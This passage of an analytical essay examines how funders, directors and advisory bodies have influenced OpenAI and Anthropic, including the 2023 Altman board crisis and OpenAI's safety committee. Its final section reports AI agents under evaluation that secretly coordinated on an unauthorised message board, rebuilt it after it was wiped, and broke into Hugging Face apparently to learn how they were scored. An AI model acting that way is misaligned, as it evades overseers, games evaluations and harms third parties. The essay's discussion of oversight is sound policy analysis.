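OpenAI's other donors gave roughly $100 million between 2016 and 2019, which would buy 100 draws and a 63% chance of success. Another $30 million would raise the chance to 73%. The participant who proposed the comparison accepted that if the lab had $1 billion available, it would be almost certain to succeed already and the extra draws would add practically nothing. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much other money was available.

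The commenter disagreed, arguing that OpenAI did not need an outstanding result to keep going. It only had to persuade someone to put in another $30 million, at whatever price. They had seen this happen as a director of Vicarious, where investors responded to the story and to small signs of progress. This is a good reply. The commenter's other point, that OpenAI could in theory draw on the pledged $1 billion, is much weaker, because most of the pledge was never paid and the largest backer stopped paying at the worst moment.

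The kind of research the extra money funded also matters. OpenAI's filing for 2018 lists two technical accomplishments, a robot hand that could manipulate objects and a system that beat a team of very strong players at the video game Dota 2. It does not mention language models, which later became the core of the business. Some of the experience of running large experiments presumably carried over, but an extra $10 million in 2018 contributed less to ChatGPT than $10 million spent on language models would have.

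So the grant most likely paid for a few extra months of research that OpenAI could not otherwise have afforded, some of it on projects that turned out to matter little.

### Anthropic's first round

Tallinn was more confident about Anthropic. He wrote in 2025 that without him and Moskovitz, the founders would "certainly" have found it no harder to raise the same amount, perhaps at a better valuation, which would have let them give up less of the company. Some people closest to the fundraising remember it very differently.

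Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, when it had no revenue or public product. Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, recalled that AI "was not viewed as this supersexy, exciting thing" to invest in. Anj Midha, an early investor, introduced the founders to 22 venture capital firms and 21 said no, according to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of Midha's interview on The Twenty Minute VC. Most of them asked what GPT-3 was. The founders had hoped for $500 million and lowered their target to about $100 million.

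Midha has some reason to exaggerate, because the story makes an early investor look far-sighted. The summary also credits Amazon with helping to close the round, though Amazon did not commit money until 2023. But Amodei's recollection broadly supports Midha's account, and the round ended at $124 million, much closer to the lower figure.

Tallinn may still be partly right, though the word "certainly" is hard to defend. He believed the founders did not want venture capitalists to have much influence, so they may not have pressed those firms as hard as possible. One of the 22 did say yes. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also joined the round, which suggests that Anthropic could attract some money from outside the group of people worried about AI. Without Tallinn and Moskovitz, Anthropic would probably have raised a smaller sum, or the same sum later.

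Anthropic had difficulty raising money for longer than Tallinn's account implies. Forbes puts its early funding at $1.1 billion, from a range of billionaires. About $500 million came from FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also donated to AI safety work. The total was enough to build an early version of Claude but far too little to train it to compete with ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Most traditional venture capitalists still stayed away. The exception was Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who led a $450 million round in May 2023.

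By the time Tallinn wrote, well-known AI founders had little trouble raising money, and he may have been judging 2021 by the conditions of 2025.

Venture capitalists could have replaced the cash but not the goodwill, which Tallinn conceded may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

Speeding up one lab does not necessarily speed up AI as a whole by the same amount. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had any public product, so Anthropic's early investors helped a second serious competitor join the race to sell chatbots rather than starting it. How much that speeds everyone up depends on how strongly the leading labs react to each other.

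### If every funder reasons the same way

Suppose a lab needs $100 million for a training run, and twelve funders are each ready to give $10 million. No funder could stop the run by refusing alone, so all twelve pay. But if three had refused, the lab would have been $10 million short.

The idea that a funder should choose for everyone in a similar position comes from functional decision theory, and Tallinn called it a fair criticism of his investing. On this theory, funders who apply the same reasoning to the same facts will reach the same answer, so each is in effect choosing between twelve payments and none, and a funder who thinks the training run is dangerous should refuse. Under causal decision theory, which is more common, people should consider what their own act will cause, so each funder in the example may as well pay.

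Wei Dai did not use this argument, although he had proposed one of the theory's forerunners. He said he was too confused about how such theories apply in practice to rely on them, and preferred common-sense ethics and ordinary game theory, which treats other people's choices as separate from one's own.

Ordinary game theory is enough to solve the problem in the example. Three of the funders can each sign a promise to refuse if the other two do. A funder who signs loses nothing if too few others join, and once all three have signed, the lab cannot pay for the run. The funders need some way to find and trust one another, but they don't need a theory about linked decisions. This was plausible in 2021, when the funders were few and rich enough to act alone.

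The promise fails if a thirteenth funder who doesn't care about safety is willing to put in $10 million. So refusing together works only when funders who care about safety hold a large share of the money the lab could realistically get. They may have held that much at Anthropic in 2021, if 21 of 22 venture capital firms had said no. Economists have studied the same condition in much larger markets, where it almost never holds.

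### When investors withhold money from other companies

The campaign against companies doing business in South Africa under apartheid was one of the largest investor boycotts in history. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) examined how share prices moved around announcements of political pressure, shareholder pressure and company withdrawals. They found little discernible effect on the companies or on South Africa's financial markets. The campaign did not noticeably reduce its targets' access to capital, though it may have worked in other ways, by isolating the government or changing opinion abroad.

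Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, explain why boycotts of this kind tend to have little financial effect. Selling pushes the share price down, which raises the company's cost of capital, the return investors require before they will supply money. Fewer projects can earn that return, so the company should grow more slowly. Berk and van Binsbergen accept each of these steps but dispute the size of the effect.

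By their estimate, the effect depends on three quantities:

- the share of all investment money that belongs to people who will not hold the targeted companies
- the share of the economy that those companies make up
- how closely the companies' returns follow the rest of the stock market.

The last of these matters because investors who don't mind the companies' conduct have to hold more of their shares. If the shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, holding more of them adds little risk, so a tiny discount is enough to attract buyers.

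Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, based on the amount of money that funds observably manage under environmental, social and governance rules. With a much more generous count from a trade group that promotes this kind of investing, they got 0.08 of a percentage point, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. Even at the larger figure, a new $100 million plant would have to earn only $80,000 more a year. Changes in share prices when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible firms were consistent with their model.

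Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors to buy the shares and press managers to change, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Their calculation concerns shares that investors trade among themselves. If refusing to buy those shares does almost nothing, an investor may as well take them and the vote that comes with them. The argument does not carry over easily to a young AI lab, because its investors give money directly to the company, and Berk and van Binsbergen treat such money as much more likely to have an effect.

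A listed oil company can usually pay for new wells from its sales, but OpenAI had almost no income other than donations at the start of 2018. A lab in that position cannot respond to a boycott by paying slightly more for capital, because it may not find another investor at any price. It has to cut experiments or lay people off.

Early money also makes later money easier to get. Anthropic used its first $1.1 billion to build the model and team that Spark Capital then backed. A lab that misses a year of results has less to show the next investor, so even a small funding gap can have a lasting effect. But if another backer arrives a month later, the gap can have no effect, which makes the argument about OpenAI hard to settle. The divestment studies average over thousands of companies, while a lab's fate in its first years may depend on a single investor's decision.

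### How quickly the money became easy to replace

Within a year of Spark's investment, Anthropic had raised $7.3 billion in five deals, including $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, according to OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.'s Hottest Start-Ups*. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion that May (Fortune, 2026).

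When Anthropic went public in November, investors asked for several times as many shares as it was offering. It increased the number for sale by about 19% and still charged more than it had planned, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026; the figure is in Singapore dollars). If a safety-minded investor had declined to buy shares, another would have bought them at the same price that day.

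The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's entire grant to OpenAI would cover about 15 hours of spending, and Anthropic's first funding round would cover about two and a half days.

Investors have become somewhat warier since then. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) described a round that OpenAI was planning in September. By December, its target valuation had fallen to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). This makes only a modest difference to OpenAI, which would have to sell about 2.3% of the company instead of 2.1% to raise $30 billion. A serious loss of confidence among lenders would matter more. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers depend on outside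 financing to buy chips, and that its computing capacity could arrive late or not at all if that financing became unavailable. No single worried investor could cause or prevent such a loss of financing.

Money was therefore probably harder to replace at Anthropic in 2021 than at OpenAI in 2017, but by 2026 almost any one investor's money was fully replaceable at either lab. OpenAI in 2017 had rich supporters who would not have let it close, though they might not have paid for all the growth that the grant allowed. Anthropic in 2021 had excellent founders but very few willing investors. In the earlier worked example, a funder with a 5% chance of changing the decisive choice needed at least 85% of the money to be replaceable. An investor in 2026 would easily meet that threshold, if a small shareholder still had a 5% chance of changing anything. Open Philanthropy might have met it in 2017. Tallinn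 and Moskovitz probably did not in 2021, so justifying their investment requires more influence, or more benefit from the safety work it pays for, than Tallinn's defence allows.

Before committing money, a funder can find out whether a lab would have had it anyway by asking who else has made a firm offer and what the lab would cut if the funder declined. A lab that has turned investors away can say so. One that has just lowered its fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million needs the money and will use it to do things it otherwise could not.

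## What a minority voice changes

When other investors would supply the same money, a funder who invests does little harm, but also does little good inside the lab unless they change how it behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had directors, donors and investors who worried about AI but lacked the votes to decide anything. There is little public evidence of what they achieved, so it also helps to look at companies in other industries, where researchers have counted how often such people get their way.

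### Open Philanthropy's four years on OpenAI's board

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Near the end of that time the board had nine directors, three of whom worked for OpenAI, including Sam Altman. Karnofsky's vote could settle a question only if the other eight directors split four against four. If each of the eight independently sides with management with probability m, the chance of an even split is

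70 × m⁴ × (1 − m)⁴

On a nine-member board, one director's vote decides the outcome only if the other eight split evenly. If those eight vote independently and each is as likely to oppose management as to support it, the chance of an even split is 27%. If each supports management 80% of the time, the chance falls below 5%, and at 90% it is about 1 in 200. Real directors do not decide independently, and many boards talk until they agree and rarely hold a close vote. A lone director therefore has to rely mainly on persuasion.

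Someone who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky said that he kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to think about them. Another person recalled a researcher at Open Philanthropy saying that his board seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from naming them. She probably knew more than any outsider, but she worked for the organisation whose decision people were questioning, and her remark reached the public second-hand. It is a reason to think that the seat changed something, but not that the change was large.

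Even a full set of board minutes might not show whether a minority director changed a lab's decisions. Suppose a director privately asks the chief executive for two more weeks of testing before a release, and the chief executive agrees. The minutes will show no disagreement. The chief executive may say the extra testing was always the plan, and the director may sincerely believe otherwise. Executives may also drop a risky proposal because they know that one director will object, which leaves the same blank record as if the director had no influence.

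In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over the next four years. One supporter of the grant thought this showed that the grant had worked, but Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, so it is doubtful that he deserves credit. A sceptic pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. After four years of such growth, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than a tenth of 1% of the total.

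Another supporter imagined that the grant had sped up the race by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, which would be an excellent trade, but thought the true speed-up was probably far greater. Someone else guessed that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the good from a 5% shift towards safety, and admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind. Open Philanthropy has not published a review, so outsiders can only guess at the size of these effects.

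### How Open Philanthropy lost the seat

Karnofsky left the board because of a potential conflict of interest, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers suspected that Karnofsky had recommended her as his replacement. Even if he did, her duties were to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy apparently had no right to choose her or her successors. People who followed the matter closely believed that the original arrangement had never bound future boards and lasted only as long as the other directors were happy with it.

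At the start of 2023, roughly half of OpenAI's directors were people known for worrying about AI risk. A year later, after the failed attempt to remove Altman, none were. One commenter thought losing the seat had destroyed the value of the whole deal, and was surprised that nobody had fought harder to keep it.

That criticism is partly fair. Open Philanthropy had lost its representative after four years, before ChatGPT existed. It could have asked for a lasting right to nominate a director, which the board could not abolish without Open Philanthropy's consent. OpenAI might have refused, but Altman had offered the seat freely, and 2017 was a good time to ask because the grant would cover about a third of the lab's spending that year.

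### What OpenAI owed its largest donor

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and co-chaired its board. He left in 2018 after failing to get control of the lab's planned for-profit company, and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity", as reported in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

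One of Musk's claims was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust can arise when a donor gives money for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must then use it for that purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to give up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

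The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found in May 2026 that he had missed the deadline, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, as Law360 notes in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

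The case therefore shows how a donor can lose rights over a lab, but it does not establish that donors have none. OpenAI argued that the time limit for suing had passed because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm opened in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that the judge had twice refused to end the case early over this question because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

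Any donor to a lab that changes gradually could face the same difficulty. If the donor sues after the first small step, the lab can say it is still keeping its promise, but if the donor waits until the change is unmistakable, the lab can say the warning signs appeared years ago. A written condition would help with both problems by tying the donor's claim to a definite event and date. For example, a grant agreement could require the lab to return any unspent money if it starts a for-profit arm. Even then, a court may be too slow to affect the most important decisions. The verdict came eight years after Musk left the board, and by then OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

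### What Anthropic's early investors could count on

Tallinn wanted Anthropic's board to include Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor he was looking for "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about".

Muehlhauser did become a director. He stepped down in May 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. No decision at Anthropic is publicly known to have depended on him, but this is weak evidence about whether he had influence, for the same reasons as in Karnofsky's case.

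The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed the new director, Jay Kreps, who runs the data software company Confluent. The trust's appointees later became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The trust's other two appointees are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. All four have run large organisations or their finances, but none became known for work on AI safety. They may be better than a safety researcher at questioning a chief executive, and the trust has a duty to the public that Tallinn's candidate did not. But Tallinn had wanted someone to represent his particular worries, and he had no right to name a replacement when that person left.

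Moskovitz's experience suggests that an investor can misunderstand even a lab's main strategy. He reportedly believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI, meaning that it would not build systems more capable than those its rivals had already built. Someone who later raised this with several Anthropic employees recalled some of them replying that it had never been a commitment, though it might have described what the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier.

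This account is second-hand on both sides, and nobody has published a document that would settle it. If it is accurate, one of Anthropic's first large investors, who had also been a board observer, was relying on an assurance that the company did not think it had given. This can happen without anyone lying, if founders sincerely describe their present plans, an investor hears a promise, and the plans then change.

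The assurance would also have been hard to apply. It was unclear whether Anthropic could match a rival's best model or had to keep its own models less capable, and whether the assurance covered models that the company trained and used only internally. An investor who wanted to rely on it would have needed to settle these points and agree on who would judge whether the company had complied.

A written promise only partly protects an investor if the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. After Anthropic issued a third version, one reader asked an employee what could still count as a violation if the company would predictably change the policy whenever it became too burdensome. A contract that the company cannot change without the investor's consent offers better protection.

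Tallinn and Moskovitz were in an unusually good position to ask for such a contract in 2021, when Anthropic was struggling to find investors. By 2026, Anthropic could easily have refused the same request.

### Advisory councils

An adviser usually has less power than an investor, and sometimes never gets to give advice. In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to consider ethical questions about AI, such as the use of face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the whole council nine days after announcing it, which was more than the employees had asked for. The council had never met, and its members had no leverage at any point.

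Axon, an American company that sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police, had an AI ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so for the time being. Three years later, the board voted eight to four against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon after the vote, following a mass shooting at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company was developing such drones to protect schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

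The vote had not stopped Axon, but the announcement caused a wider outcry, which grew when most of the board resigned. Resigning together gave the members some power because it showed the public that the company had ignored its own experts, but they could do it only once. After that, the nine who left had no say in whether the pause would last.

OpenAI set up a similar body, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in October 2025. The members study subjects such as mental health and how technology affects young people. Some of them had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first for ChatGPT and how to word the messages that warn parents when a teenager may be in distress. In announcing the council, OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make" (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025)).

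Hours later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not told his staff in advance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. All eight council members opposed the plan. They warned that people could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would almost certainly find a way in. One said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", because some people had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

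OpenAI kept working on the feature anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that at one point the age-estimation system misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The company missed its planned December 2025 launch and shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026.

The council got the result it wanted, but it probably deserves only a small part of the credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes several other obstacles. Engineers found it hard to make the models produce explicit material without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees thought the feature had little to do with OpenAI's mission. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a small gain when it faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. The Next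 Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI confirmed the decision to the *Financial Times*. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns among employees and investors and doesn't mention the council.

The advisers may still have helped. They gave the company an early, unanimous warning about harm to users, and news reports of that warning increased the risk to its reputation. An investor who doubted the plan could then point to experts who had predicted a scandal. But the advisers had no power to keep the feature on hold. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that OpenAI was still considering the feature and had set no date.

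### How often private requests from shareholders succeed

Single cases cannot show how often a minority voice works, because people mostly hear about the dramatic ones. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses a private database to study 2,152 attempts that one large investor made between 1999 and 2009 to change how 613 American public companies behaved. An attempt could involve several contacts with the company, and it counted as a success if the company made the change the investor proposed.

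Karakaş's summary of the study, also called *Active Ownership* (2015), gives a success rate of 18%, with a clear difference between kinds of request:

| | Environmental and social requests | Corporate governance requests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,252 | 900 |
| Success rate | 13% | 24% |
| Average contacts per attempt | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Successful requests took almost a year and a half on average from the first contact. Requests were more likely to succeed at companies that worried about their reputation and could afford to change. An investor who had already won a change at a company was more likely to win another there. Working with other investors or interested groups also helped, especially with environmental and social requests.

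The success rate for environmental and social requests is higher than the 5% chance of changing a decisive choice in the earlier worked example, but the two figures measure different things. The success rate includes companies that would have made the change anyway. If that was true of eight in every thirteen successes, the investor changed the outcome in only 5% of attempts. The requests also included many ordinary improvements, while the worked example concerns a choice that could affect the risk of catastrophe.

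In the year after successful requests, the companies' shares also beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1%, while nothing noticeable happened after failed requests. The changes may have made the companies more valuable, or companies that were already improving may have been more willing to agree. In either case, the study provides little evidence about how a company responds when an investor asks it to give up a large profit.

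### Three directors at ExxonMobil

In 2021, a new hedge fund called Engine No. 1 tried to change the board of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil and gas company. The fund owned 0.02% of the shares, according to CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* (2021). It argued that Exxon had no credible plan for making money as the world moved away from fossil fuels, and that its directors lacked the experience to produce one. The fund nominated four candidates, and shareholders elected three of them over management's opposition.

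Engine No. 1 won because many of Exxon's largest investors voted with it, as MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* explains. Exxon had been performing badly, so the fund's argument appealed to investors who cared only about money. The fund's tiny stake mattered mainly because it came with the right to nominate candidates.

The new directors held only three of twelve seats, but Andrew Logan of Ceres, a network of investors concerned about the environment, told Sustainable Investor that they had made a real difference. He said Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple target for cutting emissions and had never let investors meet the board. After the vote, Exxon set several targets, including net zero emissions by 2030 from the shale oil and gas operations it runs in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico. It also hired outsiders as finance chief and as head of its low-carbon business.

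In *Activist Wins Two Exxon Board Seats*, written the day after the vote, Good (2021) expected no wholesale change of strategy and noted that Exxon had already moved towards several of the fund's demands. Those earlier moves make it hard to say how much the directors caused. The Permian target also covered only Exxon's own operations there, not the much larger emissions from customers burning the oil. An AI lab could similarly respond to new directors by putting better safeguards around its current model while developing the next one as fast as before.

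### Which of these methods would work at an AI lab

The founders' shares at Anthropic and the Foundation's power to appoint directors at OpenAI prevent anyone from repeating Engine No. 1's campaign there. Private persuasion is still possible. In the study of shareholder requests, governance requests succeeded almost twice as often as environmental and social ones, which gives some guidance on what to ask for. At a lab, a funder or adviser could ask that the board see safety test results before every release, or that outside auditors report directly to the directors. These changes would cost the lab little money compared with delaying a model, and they can outlast the person who asked for them.

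Reputation probably matters for AI labs too, at least for harms that customers can see. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to worry about a chatbot that talked to children about sex. A model that might deceive its developers could be far more dangerous but cause no scandal until late, so a director who raises that problem gets less help from investors and the press.

The companies in the study were mostly large, mature and performing poorly, so their managers had reason to listen to anyone with a plan to improve. A lab that is growing fast and has plenty of willing investors has less reason to listen. That makes it more important for safety-minded investors to approach the lab together, while it still needs them. Tallinn and Moskovitz, for example, bought shares in the same round, so they could have jointly asked for a written promise about the frontier and for the right to fill Muehlhauser's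 seat when he left.

Even if a lab agrees to a request, it may do so too late. In September 2026, Christiano thought AI might be doing AI research by itself within several months to several years. If a director requested a change that month and the request took as long as the average successful one in the study, the lab would agree in early 2028.

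## Does formal power hold when it is used?

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 were a majority of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and they had unusually strong legal rights. The nonprofit controlled the company that made ChatGPT, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Investors and staff could not vote for directors. OpenAI had warned investors in its for-profit arm to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

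Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members at the time: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. It had started the year with nine, but three directors left and nobody replaced them. The four people who turned against Altman were just enough for a majority of six, but would have been one vote short on a board of nine.

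On Friday 17 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. In their announcement they wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to take Altman back, and some looked into suing. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Nobody would pay that price if the company was collapsing. Talks between Altman and the directors failed, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

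Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, and the company offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The threat was believable because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there.

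An OpenAI executive warned the directors that they had a duty not to let the company fall apart. According to *The New York Times*, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. She had a legal argument, since the nonprofit's duty was to humanity, not shareholders. But if the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's researchers would probably have gone to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could overrule the managers.

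Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Fried and colleagues on this danger, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and colleagues argue that guardians like these directors can hurt investors and achieve the opposite of what they want. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the territories Israel occupies. The next year, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there. The directors had rights over the brand, but Unilever owned the business and could sell part of it.

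At OpenAI, the two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as CEO, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman made two concessions: he accepted an outside investigation and did not immediately return to the board.

### Was it about safety?

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, interviewing dozens of people and collecting more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 it concluded that the directors had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board had acted within its rights, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

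OpenAI published only a summary of these findings. The board that commissioned the review was itself formed under the deal to reinstate Altman, and it gave him back his board seat as soon as the review ended. But Shear, who had no such stake in the outcome, wrote during the crisis that the board did not remove Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked.

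These accounts are compatible. The directors had come to believe that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, though they were not trying to stop a particular model. Directors with other jobs see little of a lab themselves, so if they cannot trust the chief executive's reports, they cannot oversee safety, even when there is no immediate danger.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is a poor guide to what would happen if a board held back a dangerous model. The directors never told the staff about a danger that might have justified losing Altman. Delaying one model would threaten the value of employees' shares much less than dismissing the chief executive did. Many of the staff would also have seen the test results themselves, and some might take the board's side.

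The OpenAI case is much better evidence about drastic decisions. The directors lost because the staff could leave together, with a rich company ready to hire them. Defeating the directors took no court order or change to OpenAI's rules. A board whose staff can leave like this needs to win over a good part of them before it acts, which is hard while planning a dismissal in secret. Safety-minded people also lost every seat they held because of the attempt.

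### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI now has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a single release, a less drastic power than dismissing someone. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Since the reorganisation of October 2025, its powers have rested on OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

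These commitments should make the committee harder to sideline than the 2023 board was. OpenAI has to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight. Their staff meet senior OpenAI managers four times a year and the nonprofit's board twice a year, and the attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks the agreement. The company's charter also gives safety priority over profit, so shareholders with a large enough stake could sue if directors ignored that priority.

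But the committee's members may find its power hard to use. In late 2025 they were Kolter, D'Angelo (the only director to keep his seat after the 2023 crisis), Paul Nakasone (a retired general who had led the National Security Agency) and Nicole Seligman (a lawyer and former Sony executive). All four were part-time, and the committee had no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had campaigned against OpenAI's first reorganisation plan, doubted whether the members would have the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars.

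They also have mixed loyalties, because everyone but Kolter was a director of the company too. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The OpenAI Foundation's own 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the reorganisation, so a halt that cut the company's value by 10% would have cost the foundation $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it planned to spend on philanthropy. It is also entitled to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years.

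The settlement required the Foundation to add another director who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, fits that description. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what the managers tell the directors without owing duties to the company's shareholders. If the other committee members are the same as in 2025, he and Kolter need one more vote for a majority of the five.

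The committee sees a model late in the process. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, then Altman or his delegate makes a decision, which the committee can veto.

In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for releases to be delayed until OpenAI had added safeguards. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

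### After the break-in at Hugging Face

The committee faced a serious test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

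OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a very capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem, and later concluded that, to solve hard tasks, the models had used misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend.

The committee's best-known power, halting a release, was of no use because the attack happened during internal testing, when OpenAI was not releasing anything. LessWrong readers raised this weakness with Christiano two months later. The committee can also demand safeguards, which could have helped, but only if its members had known that the testing was unsafe.

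There may have been warning signs. Before describing the attack, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the message board emerged and how the agents rebuilt it after someone wiped it. If anyone at OpenAI understood at the time what this meant, a committee with the right to hear about it could have ordered a stop. Without its own staff, the committee was unlikely to find the message board by itself.

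OpenAI afterwards paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By November it was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use in which a model could operate tools. It had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models.

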